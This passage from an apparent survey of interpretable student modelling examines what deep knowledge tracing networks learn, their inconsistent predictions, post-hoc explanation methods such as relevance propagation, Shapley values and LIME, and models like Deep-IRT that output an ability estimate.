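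On 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, AsymMirai predicted cancer within one year with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71, also a gap of 0.05.

AsymMirai only partly simplifies Mirai. A radiologist can see where it finds differences between the two breasts, but the features it compares still come from Mirai's network, and nobody has named them.

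## Tests of what deep knowledge tracing has learned

Nobody has named the features in DKT's hidden state, but researchers can feed a trained network the answers of an invented student and record how its predictions change. These tests suggest that the state contains plenty of information about a student's general ability, and that a few recent answers can change the state too much.

### A student who is always right

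In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Ding and Larson (2021) used a larger data set to repeat some experiments they had first published in 2019. They recorded the network's internal values, including the hidden state, after each answer. They then plotted each long list of values as a point using t-SNE, a method that places similar lists close together.

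After a student's first answer, the points formed two clusters, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with no grouping by skill within either. The network's state depended more on whether the student was right than on which skill the question tested.

They then simulated a student who answers 100 questions on a single skill correctly. The network's state started in a different place for each of three randomly chosen skills but ended in nearly the same place for all three, and it barely moved after about 20 answers. Other skills gave the same result, and students who were always wrong also ended up at a shared point. t-SNE can distort distances, but Ding and Larson also measured the distances between the original lists, which became extremely small.

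DKT's predictions depend only on its state, so after enough right answers it makes almost the same predictions for a student who has practised only fractions as for one who has practised only decimals. BKT would give the two students quite different estimates. Ding and Larson conclude that DKT is more likely learning a model of ability than tracking each skill.

Success on fractions can reasonably raise the prediction for decimals somewhat, since Khajah and colleagues found that students who do well on some skills tend to do well on the next. But it should raise the prediction less than success on decimals does. The test is extreme, though. A tutor would normally move a student on long before the hundredth right answer, so the training data probably contain few such students. The state may retain more about separate skills for students with mixed records.

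### Relations between skills

Piech and colleagues had claimed that a trained network reveals how exercises relate to one another. Their measure, the influence score, starts by giving the network one right answer on skill i and noting its predicted chance of success on skill j, written y(j|i). It then divides this by the sum of the same chance over every skill k that could have come first:

J(i, j) = y(j|i) / Σₖ y(j|k)

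Suppose the model predicts a 0.8 chance of a right answer on y-intercepts after a right answer on x-intercepts, and a 0.6 chance after a right answer on either of two other skills. Each influence score is the chance divided by the sum of all three, so x-intercepts scores 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.40 and the other skills score 0.30 each. Dividing by the sum prevents an easy skill from appearing related to everything.

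Montero, Arora and colleagues, in *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Model Interactions Among Skills?*, asked whether DKT uses such relations. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, report that the study showed DKT shares information between skills and works well even when students switch back and forth between them.

A teacher may not recognise these relations. *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Learn Semantic Relations Between Knowledge Components?* (Karbasi, Saiedi and colleagues, 2026) compared DKT's influence scores with the similarity of the questions' wording on three ASSISTments data sets. It tested nine ways of turning question texts into a numerical description of each skill, and the highest correlation with the influence scores was 0.09. A much cruder measure, the number of students who had practised both skills,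 correlated more strongly with the scores on two of the three data sets, at 0.16 and 0.15.

The links between skills in DKT therefore seem to depend partly on which topics students study together. But even a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, since the scores come from the network's state after a single answer, and Ding and Larson saw no grouping by skill at that point. Karbasi and colleagues did not check whether a retrained network would give the same scores.

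In *Extracting Causal Relations in Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Hong, Karbasi and Pottie (2025) gave the network 100 right answers in a row instead of one. After one right answer on adding and subtracting decimals, the network's three highest predictions for other skills were all in geometry. After 100, they were for ordering integers, multiplying and dividing integers, and adding whole numbers. Hong and colleagues consider these skills more relevant to decimals.

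But if every skill leads to the same state, 100 right answers on geometry would produce nearly the same list, and these three skills may just be easy. Hong and colleagues' version of the influence score can't rule this out because it divides by the sum over the skills being predicted rather than the skills practised. An easy skill therefore scores highly whatever the student has worked on.

They also argue that DKT learns prerequisites, which run in one direction only. They obtained a graph of prerequisites by deleting the weaker links until no loops remained, so the lack of loops is not evidence about the network. DKT predicted better when they retrained it on the skills that still had links than on random sets of skills (0.727 against 0.721 on the 2012 ASSISTments data, for example). They acknowledge that the sets may also have differed in difficulty or in the students who practised them.

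### Networks with random weights

Ding and Larson also tested how two changes affect DKT's accuracy. In one test, they interleaved each student's answers on different skills, keeping the order within each skill. This makes no difference to BKT. In the other, they left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. The table gives the AUCs.

| Data | PFA | DKT | DKT, answers reordered | DKT, random recurrent weights |
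|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10, version b | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10, version c | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| ASSISTments 2014–15 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| KDD Cup | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| EdNet | – | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Reordering lowered the AUC on every data set, so DKT uses the order of answers across different skills. This is not necessarily a fault, because reordering can mix answers from different days, which destroys real information about how a student is doing at the moment.

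The drop of 0.10 on version b is probably misleading. Ding and Larson describe that version as free of duplicates, but DKT scores 0.82 on it, well above the corrected score of about 0.75. If version b still lists some questions once per skill, reordering would separate the copies and remove much of the leak. On version c, which reproduces the corrected score, the drop is only 0.04.

The network with random weights came within 0.03 of the trained one on every data set. Ding and Larson infer that DKT doesn't properly learn how answers depend on earlier ones. In their view, its gains come simply from turning the answers into long lists of numbers, which helps the output layer separate likely successes from likely failures. They borrowed the test from *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019), which found that the best random networks for representing sentences scored on average only 1.7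 points below a well-known trained one.

This inference is too strong. A recurrent network with random weights still combines each new answer with its previous state, so the state contains a fading trace of recent answers. Wieting and Kiela describe reservoir computing, an established family of methods that relies on this. The output layer then learns to use the trace to make predictions for each skill. In a network with 200 hidden units and 50 skills, that layer has 10,050 parameters, about 50 times as many as BKT has for the same skills.

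The comparison with PFA also counts against the inference. The random network only ties with PFA on version c and does slightly worse on the 2014–15 data, so DKT's small lead over PFA on those two data sets depends on training the recurrent weights. But on the KDD Cup data, the random network beats PFA by 0.05, and training adds another 0.03.

Piech and colleagues called the hidden state a representation of the student's knowledge. A high AUC is poor evidence about what the state represents, because a state computed with random weights gives nearly the same AUC.

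### An unlabelled ability

Vie and Kashima divide DKT into an encoder, which summarises past answers as the hidden state h, and a decoder, which turns that summary into a prediction. For skill k, the decoder computes

P = σ(h · v + w)

where v is the row of output weights for that skill and w is its constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Multidimensional IRT, which gives each student several abilities instead of one, uses almost the same formula:

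P = σ(θ · v + w)

Here θ lists the student's abilities, v is how much the question depends on each one, and w is how easy the question is. Suppose a student has abilities of 1.0 and −0.5, and a question has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and an easiness of 0.2. The sum is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, which gives a 0.67 chance of a right answer. Vie and Kashima therefore describe DKT as a multidimensional IRT model in which the abilities change over time.

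On this reading, DKT has something like a difficulty parameter. In Vie and Kashima's version, a new student's hidden state is zero, so the first prediction for each skill depends only on w.

DKT also has a candidate for the missing ability estimate, the log-odds of a right answer, which can be computed as h · v + w for each student, skill and moment. Khalid and colleagues accept this kind of number as an ability when it comes from PFA, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't also count as one when it comes from DKT.

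In PFA, the number for a skill changes only when the student answers a question on that skill, and each answer changes it by a fixed amount. In DKT, an answer on any skill can change it, and the size of the change depends on everything the student did before.

In multidimensional IRT with fixed question parameters, re-estimating θ after a right answer can't lower the predicted chance of answering the same question correctly, because the estimate moves towards values of θ that make a right answer more likely. DKT updates h with learned weights, and nothing in its equations prevents that chance from falling. So h doesn't qualify as an ability just because DKT shares a decoder with IRT.

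Vie and Kashima also tested a version that compresses h into a single number, then adds terms for the question, the skill, and past successes and failures. On 20 fraction exercises answered by 536 students, it had an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.844 for DKT. On ASSISTments it had 0.726 and DKT had 0.701, but logistic regression without a neural network reached 0.748. One number per student may be enough for good predictions. However, the modified model's decoder also had counts that DKT's lacked, and those may explain much of the gain.

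### Predictions that move the wrong way

Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, found that DKT's predictions for a skill sometimes fall after a right answer on that skill or rise after a wrong one. They call this the reconstruction problem. They also found that predictions for many skills swing up and down from one answer to the next, which they call wavy transitions.

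In one ASSISTments record, a student got a question on ordering decimals wrong, and DKT then raised the student's predicted chance of success on that skill. Yeung and Yeung attribute this to the training penalty, which at each step covers only the prediction for the next question. If questions on ordering fractions often follow questions on ordering decimals, training corrects the prediction for fractions but not the one for decimals.

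Yeung and Yeung counted students' answers to test whether the network could have discovered a prerequisite, so that a mistake on decimals matters mainly for fractions. When a student got decimals wrong and fractions came next, the fractions answer was also wrong 82% of the time (367 of 448). In the opposite order, the figure was 80% (361 of 451). The two skills seem to depend on each other about equally.

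Their remedy adds three terms to the original penalty L:

L′ = L + λᵣ·r + λ₁·w₁ + λ₂·w₂²

- r applies the usual penalty to the question the student has just answered.
- w₁ is the average size of the change in the predictions, over all skills, from one answer to the next.
- w₂² is the average of the squared changes, which penalises large jumps more heavily.

The λs set how much each term counts. If the predictions for three skills go from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, the changes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0. For that step, w₁ is 0.13 and w₂² is 0.033.

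The next table compares plain DKT with the version trained on all three terms. The middle columns show how often the prediction for the skill or exercise just answered moved in the right direction, up after a right answer and down after a wrong one. (These percentages are converted from Yeung and Yeung's own measure and assume that no prediction stayed exactly the same.)

| Data | AUC, plain | AUC, with penalties | Right direction, plain | Right direction, with penalties | w₁, plain | w₁, with penalties |
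|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.821 | 0.823 | 65% | 72% | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 81% | 91% | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.734 | 0.729 | 56% | 65% | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| Statics | 0.816 | 0.835 | 37% | 74% | 0.136 | 0.007 |
| Simulated students | 0.826 | 0.826 | 42% | 95% | 0.043 | 0.020 |

On the statics data, plain DKT moved the prediction the wrong way 63% of the time and still had an AUC of 0.816. The statics and simulated data label each exercise separately, and every simulated student answers each exercise only once, so the prediction for an exercise they have already done is never tested in training on those students. The fault is less common on the ASSISTments data, which use skill labels that come up repeatedly.

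A rise in the estimate after a wrong answer isn't always an error. With the parameters used earlier for BKT, a wrong answer raises a student's estimate from 0.05 to 0.11, because the chance of learning from the exercise outweighs the evidence from the wrong answer. PFA's estimate also rises after a wrong answer whenever ρ is positive. But BKT's estimate never falls after a right answer unless its parameters are absurd, so a fall after a right answer is stronger evidence against DKT than a rise after a wrong one.

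Yeung and Yeung's complaint about wavy predictions is also open to dispute, because an estimate of a student's knowledge can reasonably change when new evidence arrives, even if the knowledge itself hasn't changed. They object that one mistake lowers DKT's predictions for most skills at once, and they are right that a mistake on one skill needn't mean that the student's knowledge of the others has faded.

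Lee, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency and Monotonicity Regularization for Neural Knowledge Tracing*, trained networks to make such changes. They inserted right answers to randomly chosen questions into students' records and penalised the network if its later predictions fell. With this and some related penalties, DKT's AUC rose from 0.744 to 0.791 on the 2017 ASSISTments data and by less than 0.02 on three other data sets. When they penalised the opposite pattern on the 2015 data, the AUC dropped to 0.665. A right answer to almost any question therefore seems to predict better performance on later ones.

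A sound ability estimate should therefore move a little after every answer. The waviness terms can't be used to determine how much, because a model that never changed its predictions would have no waviness. Yeung and Yeung acknowledge that nobody knows how low these measures should be.

### The Khan Academy study

Yamkovenko and colleagues examined how such behaviour would affect a working platform. They trained a recurrent DKT network and SAKT, the attention model, on about 114 million answers by 563,954 students in Khan Academy's sixth-grade mathematics course. Both models had an AUC of 0.81 on 140,989 other students.

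The comparison with IRT was a separate, smaller test. The models were trained on 14,713 students with long records and had to predict the last quarter of the answers of 4,881 other students. The recurrent network had an AUC of 0.79, SAKT 0.77 and IRT 0.74. However, IRT estimated each student's ability from the first three quarters and kept it fixed, while the networks took in every new answer. Wilson and colleagues, who re-estimated ability before each prediction, had found IRT as good as DKT or better, so part of the 0.05 gap between the recurrent network and IRT probably comes from the set-up.

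All the models were poor at predicting wrong answers. In the large test, the recurrent network's specificity was 0.48, so of the roughly 290 wrong answers in a typical 1,000, it would predict about 139 and miss 151. It would also predict that about 71 of the 710 right answers would be wrong. In the smaller test, its specificity was 0.39 and IRT's was 0.34.

Raising the cut-off above 0.5 would catch more wrong answers, but it would also flag more right answers as wrong. Yamkovenko and colleagues also tried balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers in training, adding layers, and including the text of the questions, but none of these solved the problem. The wrong answers that the networks missed tended to be isolated. Specificity was lower for students with a larger share of wrong answers that came straight after a right one (correlation −0.78).

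Isolated errors may be slips by students who know the skill, which no model could predict. A high prediction before a slip is still a fair estimate of what the student knows. BKT would also miss every slip by a student who has mastered a skill, because it would predict success every time. Low specificity therefore exaggerates how many real gaps in knowledge the networks miss, though the log doesn't show by how much.

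The remaining tests used 2,773 students from school districts that pay for the platform. For new students, AUC and specificity rose steeply over the first 10 to 20 answers and then levelled off. Yamkovenko and colleagues advise against using the predictions before that point and suggest using a fixed set of opening questions or an IRT-based adaptive test until then. Even after about 50 answers, reversing the latest one typically changed the next prediction by 0.06 to 0.10, so an accidental click could noticeably alter it.

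One test of the effect of order used two invented students who gave the same 14 answers. One got seven questions on ratios right and then seven on negative signs wrong. The other answered the negative-sign questions first. Their final predicted chances of getting a ratio question right differed by more than 0.10. Across all pairs of 38 exercises from three units, the average difference was 0.28. BKT, PFA and basic IRT would have given both students identical final estimates.

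A difference of 0.28 could easily decide whether a tutor moves a student on. It comes from unusual histories, though. Few real students get seven questions right and then seven wrong, and the researchers had trained the networks on students who mostly followed the course order. But the direction of the effect fits Ding and Larson's finding that the network's state depends heavily on whether answers are right and less on which skill the questions test.

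Yamkovenko and colleagues conclude that specificities below 0.5 rule out high-stakes uses that depend on identifying students who don't understand a concept. IRT also fails by that standard, even though it has an explicit ability estimate. The objection about the effect of order applies more specifically to DKT, and they consider the models particularly unsuitable for assessing a student's overall knowledge across many skills.

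They still accept DKT for deciding how much a student should practise in a course with a fixed order, provided that everyone has to answer a minimum number of questions on each skill, so that a mistaken prediction can't cause a student to skip one. They are more wary of letting students choose their own order and using the predictions as a profile of what each student knows. A run of wrong answers on one topic would lower the estimates for all the others, including topics the student had done well on, and a teacher might step in where no help was needed.

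## Explaining a deep model after training

When a few wrong answers on one topic lower DKT's predictions for other topics, a teacher would want to know which answers caused the drop. Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to identify those answers. They use a separate calculation to explain one of the trained network's outputs without changing the network. Most of the methods researchers have used on student models assign each past answer or other input a share of the prediction.

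### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network from one output, such as the predicted chance that a student will answer a subtraction question correctly. It treats that number as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the units that fed into the output, then among the units that fed into those, until all of it has reached the student's past answers.

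Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, applied this method to DKT. Most units in the network add up signals from other units. If unit i has the value aᵢ and the connection to unit j has the weight wᵢⱼ, the signal is wᵢⱼaᵢ, and unit j's total is aⱼ. The relevance that goes back from j to i is

R(i ← j) = R(j) · wᵢⱼaᵢ / (aⱼ + ε)

ε is a tiny number, with the same sign as aⱼ, that prevents division by zero. Suppose three signals of 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4 add up to 2.0, and unit j has a relevance of 0.8. The signals then receive relevances of 0.60, 0.36 and −0.16.

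The long short-term memory version of DKT also multiplies signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal gets through. Lu and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, because the gate has already had its effect by shrinking the signal. As a result, if a wrong answer matters because it closes a gate and erases the memory of an earlier success, it gets no relevance for that effect.

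In their worked example, a student has answered seven questions and the network gives a 0.746 chance of success on another subtraction question.

| Question | Skill | Answer | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addition | right | 0.15 |
| 2 | Addition | right | 0.17 |
| 3 | Area of a rectangle | wrong | −0.05 |
| 4 | Area of a rectangle | right | 0.09 |
| 5 | Subtraction | wrong | −0.20 |
| 6 | Subtraction | right | 0.50 |
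| 7 | Subtraction | right | 0.58 |

These values look sensible. Subtraction counts most, and addition counts more than geometry even though the student did the addition questions earlier. But the two highest values also belong to the two latest answers, so recency may explain part of the pattern.

The relevances add up to 1.24, not 0.746, probably because the rule discards the share that belongs to the network's constants. A teacher therefore can't read 0.58 as 58 percentage points of the prediction.

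### How Lu and colleagues tested the relevance scores

The group trained DKT on 325,637 answers from the 2009–2010 ASSISTments data and tested it on 48,673 sequences of 15 questions each. The network received the first 14 answers in each sequence and predicted the fifteenth, correctly in 34,311 cases. For those cases, the group checked how often right answers had positive relevance and wrong answers had negative relevance. In most of these sequences, at least 90% of the answers fit this pattern.

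This is weak evidence that the scores are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computes. A rule that ignored the network and gave +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one would pass 100% of the time. A faithful method should sometimes fail this check, because DKT's predictions don't always rise after a right answer or fall after a wrong one. In Yeung and Yeung's tests on data from the same source, the prediction for the skill just answered moved in the expected direction only about 65% of the time.

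Lu and colleagues also deleted answers from the sequences and ran the network again. They deleted the answers with the highest relevance first if the network had predicted success, and those with the lowest relevance first if it had predicted failure. Accuracy fell much faster than with random deletion where the original prediction was correct, and improved where it was wrong.

This test does use the network, but random deletion is too weak a baseline. It removes a mixture of right and wrong answers, whereas deletion by relevance removes mostly right answers when the network predicts success. Deleting right answers at random might lower the prediction nearly as much. A harder test would compare deletion by relevance with a simple rule, such as deleting the most recent right answers first.

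Finally, they averaged the relevances to find which skill mattered most for predicting each other skill. The resulting map had clusters that roughly matched algebra, geometry and statistics. But only skills that appeared in the same sequence of 15 questions could be linked, so some of this structure may come from the order in which students encountered the topics. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (2024) describes other work that applies relevance propagation to recurrent student models.

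### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In knowledge tracing, the players are a student's past answers and the payoff is the change in the model's prediction.

Suppose a student has given two answers. The network predicts a 0.50 chance of success without either answer, 0.60 with only the first, 0.45 with only the second, and 0.70 with both. The first answer adds 0.10 on its own and 0.25 when the second is included, so its credit is the average, 0.175. The second answer lowers the prediction by 0.05 on its own and raises it by 0.10 when the first is included, so its credit is 0.025. The two credits add up to 0.20, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.70.

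The second answer gets a small credit, 0.025, because two opposite effects largely cancel out. A teacher who saw only that number might conclude that the answer hardly mattered, although it made a fair difference in each case.

The credits don't provide an ability estimate either. Adding them to the starting value of 0.50 gives 0.70, the prediction DKT had already made. For a harder question, the four predictions would be different, and the credits might be too, even though the student hadn't changed. Relevance scores have the same limitation.

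The calculation takes much more computation for longer histories, because it needs a prediction for every subset of the answers. Fourteen answers have 16,384 subsets, and 100 answers have about 10³⁰. The widely used software package SHAP therefore estimates the credits from a sample of subsets, though it can compute them exactly for models made of decision trees.

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, used the exact version on a tree model with 13 named inputs, such as a question's difficulty and the student's past accuracy on the skill. One student had got all 21 test questions wrong, and the model predicted a 0.108 chance of success on the next. The inputs with the largest negative credits were recent accuracy (−1.254 on the log-odds scale) and accuracy on the skill (−1.221). This explanation is easy to understand, but a teacher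 who had already seen the 21 wrong answers would learn little from it.

### Local surrogates

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one for records similar to a particular student's. LIME, the best-known method, creates artificial students whose records differ slightly from the real student's and gets the network's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to those predictions, giving more weight to the records closest to the real one. The slopes of the linear model serve as the explanation.

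To apply the same idea to the two answers above, suppose each missing answer halves a record's weight, so the full record has weight 1, each record with one answer has weight 0.5, and the empty record has weight 0.25. The best-fitting linear model then has a slope of 0.20 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second. A third approach is to remove one answer at a time from the full record and see how far the prediction falls.

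| Method | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Local surrogate with the weights above | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Removing one answer at a time | 0.25 | 0.10 |

All three rows are calculated correctly from the same four predictions, but the second answer is four times as important in the last row as in the first. The methods differ in how much weight they give to situations other than the student's actual one. The network does not determine which of those situations matter, so a person has to decide.

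### Attention weights

Attention models such as SAKT seem to have a built-in explanation, because a large attention weight on a past answer is easily taken as a sign that the answer mattered. Unlike these successors, the original DKT has no attention weights.

An attention weight multiplies a list of numbers that represents a past answer, so the answer's effect on the prediction depends on both the weight and those numbers. Suppose one answer has a weight of 0.8 and would contribute 0.1 at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.2 and would contribute −1.0. Their actual contributions are 0.08 and −0.20. The second answer has the larger effect despite its smaller weight, and a reader can't tell from the weight that the effect is negative.

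Padi and colleagues say it is contested whether attention can serve as an explanation, citing two papers from 2019, *Attention is not Explanation* and the reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Attention weights accurately describe one step of the calculation, but researchers dispute how much that step reveals about the prediction.

### Disagreement about the same students

The differences between methods are also large on real student records. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five online courses at EPFL, a Swiss university. The inputs were weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on videos. For 100 students per course, they explained each prediction with LIME, two approximations to Shapley values, and two counterfactual methods. The counterfactual methods look for changes to a student's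 record that would alter the prediction or leave it the same.

On a ten-week signal-processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features in total, where the possible range was from five (complete agreement) to 25 (complete disagreement). LIME put all its weight on the second half of the course, while one of the counterfactual methods also picked out behaviour in the first week. As expected, the two Shapley approximations gave similar results.

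When the researchers compared all five courses, the explanations clustered by explainer rather than by course. The choice of explainer affected the importance scores more than the network and students did.

*Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared LIME and SHAP on nine courses and again found no strong agreement between them. Some of the disagreement arises because LIME keeps only ten features by default, while SHAP can spread small credits over hundreds of weekly values. But this doesn't explain why the two methods sometimes gave the same feature opposite signs. For example, starting quizzes early counted in a student's favour under LIME and against the student under SHAP, so a teacher could give opposite advice depending on which method the school used.

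Swamy and colleagues also interviewed 26 university teachers and asked which explanation they agreed with most. One option was a decoy in which the researchers had switched some features from signs of passing to signs of failing. The teachers had no consistent favourite and often chose the decoy, which shows that an explanation can seem right to an expert without being faithful to the model. The result doesn't show that LIME or SHAP was wrong, because the teachers were judging what helps students pass, not what the network had computed.

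### Testing faithfulness

Early tests of faithfulness altered the inputs that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed, much as Lu and colleagues did by deleting answers. But an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. To address this, researchers working on images proposed in 2019 to retrain the model with the top-ranked inputs removed.

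Padi and colleagues used this procedure on their tree model for the 2012 ASSISTments data. With all 13 inputs, the model had an AUC of 0.777. Retraining it without the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest lowered the AUC to 0.647, while removing five at random lowered it to 0.750 on average. But removing the top five inputs from either of two simpler importance measures lowered the AUC about as much as SHAP did, to 0.647 and 0.668. When the researchers removed seven inputs, one of the simpler measures clearly did better than SHAP.

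Retraining also produces a different model, which can make up for a missing input by relying more on a similar one. The test therefore shows which inputs are hard to replace, and these may not be the ones the original model relied on most. Padi and colleagues tested only overall rankings, not the explanations for individual students that a teacher would see.

A faithful explanation can also describe a model that has learned from bad data. Padi and colleagues first used a version of the 2009 data that contained the repeated rows that had inflated DKT's early scores. SHAP ranked accuracy on the last ten answers first, with an average credit of 1.384. After they removed the repeats, this feature fell to fifth, with an average credit of 0.213. The original ranking correctly reflected the model's use of leaked answers, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a fact about students.

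In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures of explanation quality gave the intact version a better score. One measure compares the credit given to random groups of inputs with how much the prediction changes when those inputs are replaced by their averages. It gave the intact version a better score 98% of the time. Another, called infidelity, did so only 35% of the time when the damage was shuffling each feature's effects among its values. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few features usually gave the damaged version the better score.

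### Predictors built from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer also proposed their own measure. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

With SHAP, they plot the credit a feature, such as age, gets in each person's prediction against the feature's value. They then average the credits within 20 ranges of the feature to get a curve. To predict a new case, they read one value from each curve and add them up. They fit only the overall level, so the predictor's accuracy comes from the explanation rather than from extra learning. When they shuffle the values along each curve, the predictor does worse than always guessing the average.

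They used 13 real data sets, none of them about education, and four types of opaque model. The table shows average AUCs for predicting actual outcomes in the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque model | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
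| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

(A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction when everyone's value for one feature is set to the same number.)

Selbæk and Hammer write that these results are some evidence against Rudin's view that people should use an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. The opaque model was 0.017 more accurate than the additive model, and the best explanation gave almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model did. By their argument, a hospital could keep the more accurate model and lose very little by explaining it.

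Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque model's extra accuracy to interactions between features, which curves that are added up can't represent. An additive explanation therefore leaves out the part of the model that makes it more accurate. In the example with two answers, it would give the second answer a single credit, although that answer raises the prediction for a student with the first answer and lowers it for a student without it. If a student's result depended on that combination, the explanation would omit the reason for the result.

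Predicting the outcome well is also easier than reproducing the model. Across all 13 data sets, the SHAP predictor accounted for only about 80% of the variance in the opaque models' predictions. The additive model has a slightly higher AUC than the SHAP predictor, and its curves describe its own calculations exactly. It therefore seems preferable when someone needs to check how a decision was reached and a loss of 0.017 in AUC is tolerable.

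The comparison may also understate how accurate interpretable models can be, because its additive model had no terms for pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model included such terms and was as accurate as boosted trees.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to DKT. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model, but only if the features are independent. Features of student records are far from independent. In Padi and colleagues' data, for example, several measures of past accuracy correlated with one another at 0.5 to 0.7. DKT also responds to the order of answers, which a separate curve for each feature can't show unless someone first encodes the order as features. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their score doesn't measure whether people can understand an explanation and doesn't settle questions of auditing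 or contesting a decision.

### Reading ability from the hidden state

A different approach is to look for ability inside the network. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that someone trains to predict a known quantity from a network's hidden state while leaving the network unchanged. For DKT it might be

ability = u · h + c

where h is the hidden state, u is a list of weights and c is a constant. This would give a number for each student after every answer, which credits and relevance scores don't. Khalid and colleagues wrote only that there is no *immediate* way to extract an ability from h, so they left room for something like this.

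DKT's output layer already contains a linear read-out of this kind for each skill, but these read-outs are trained to predict answers. A probe adds something new only if it is trained to predict something else, and nobody can observe ability directly to use it as the training target.

An ability read-out from the hidden state can be checked against an IRT estimate from the same answers. *RegKT* (Girard, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar read-out together with the network and checks it this way. But agreement shows only that the hidden state can reproduce the IRT estimate, which a school could have computed directly. Simulated students allow an exact check because their true ability is known, though real students may not learn the way the simulation assumes.

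A probe also can't recover information that the hidden state has lost. Ding and Larson found that long runs of right answers on different skills led DKT to nearly the same state, so a probe would show hardly any difference between students who had practised different skills. Overall ability is therefore a more realistic target than a separate ability for each skill. Even an estimate of overall ability would be sensitive to the order of answers, because DKT is.

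A successful probe might also reveal little about what the network learned in training. Ding and Larson's networks with random recurrent weights predicted answers almost as well as trained ones, so a probe might work on them too. To check for this, researchers would need to run the same probe on an untrained network and see how much worse it did.

Researchers could also check whether the network uses the quantity the probe estimates. In DKT, moving the hidden state one unit in the probe's direction u changes the log-odds of success on skill k by u · vₖ, where vₖ is the vector of output weights for that skill. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8). The log-odds rise by 1.0 for a skill with weights (1.0, 0.5) and fall by 0.44 for a skill with weights (−1.0, 0.2). If higher "ability" lowered the predictions for many skills, it would be hard to justify calling the quantity ability, even if the probe matched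 its target closely.

The most useful check would compare the probe's estimates with scores on a post-test taken outside the tutor. Researchers would fit the probe on one group of students and apply it to others at the end of their practice. To be worth having, the probe should predict post-test scores better than the share of practice questions each student got right does.

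## Models built to output an ability estimate

Since 2019, several groups have designed networks that output a number called ability, instead of using a probe to look for ability in a network trained only to predict answers. Some use the IRT formula to compute the network's final prediction. Others add a training penalty that pulls one output towards an IRT ability estimate, or build a model of learning into the network.

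Most of these models meet Khalid and colleagues' definition of interpretability because they give an explicit estimate of ability. But a variable's name doesn't affect the calculation, so renaming "ability" to "unit 17" would leave every prediction the same. Whether the number measures ability depends on how the model computes it and on whether it agrees with anything besides the answers used in training.

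### An IRT formula as the last step

Yeung built Deep-IRT on an earlier network, the dynamic key-value memory network (DKVMN). DKT keeps everything about a student in one hidden state, whereas DKVMN divides it among memory slots. Each slot represents an unnamed concept that the network learns by itself. The slot's key describes the concept and is the same for all students, while its value summarises the student's state on that concept and changes after every answer.

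Deep-IRT predicts the answer to a question as follows:

1. It looks up a list of numbers, k, that represents the question. It compares k with every key and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1.
2. It uses those weights to average the values into a list r, which summarises what the student knows that bears on the question.
3. It joins r and k and computes a new list, f = tanh(W₁[r, k] + b₁).
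4. An "ability network" computes θ = tanh(W₂f + b₂).
5. A "difficulty network" computes β = tanh(W₃k + b₃).
6. The chance of a right answer is P = σ(3θ − β).

Suppose two slots hold single numbers, 0.6 and −0.2, and the question's weights for them are 0.75 and 0.25. Then r is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If the later steps give θ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the chance of a right answer is σ(3 × 0.5 − 0.3) = σ(1.2), or 0.77. θ is multiplied by 3 because tanh keeps θ and β between −1 and 1, and without the factor no prediction could exceed 0.88.

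After the student answers, the network erases part of each slot's value and adds new numbers, in proportion to the slot's weight for that question. The first slot in the example would therefore change more than the second.

The difficulty β depends only on the question, so it is the same for every student, as in IRT. The ability θ is more doubtful because it comes from f, which contains the question's list k as well as the student's r. A student in Deep-IRT can therefore have a different θ for each question, even if nothing in the memory has changed, whereas a student's θ in IRT is the same whichever question comes next.

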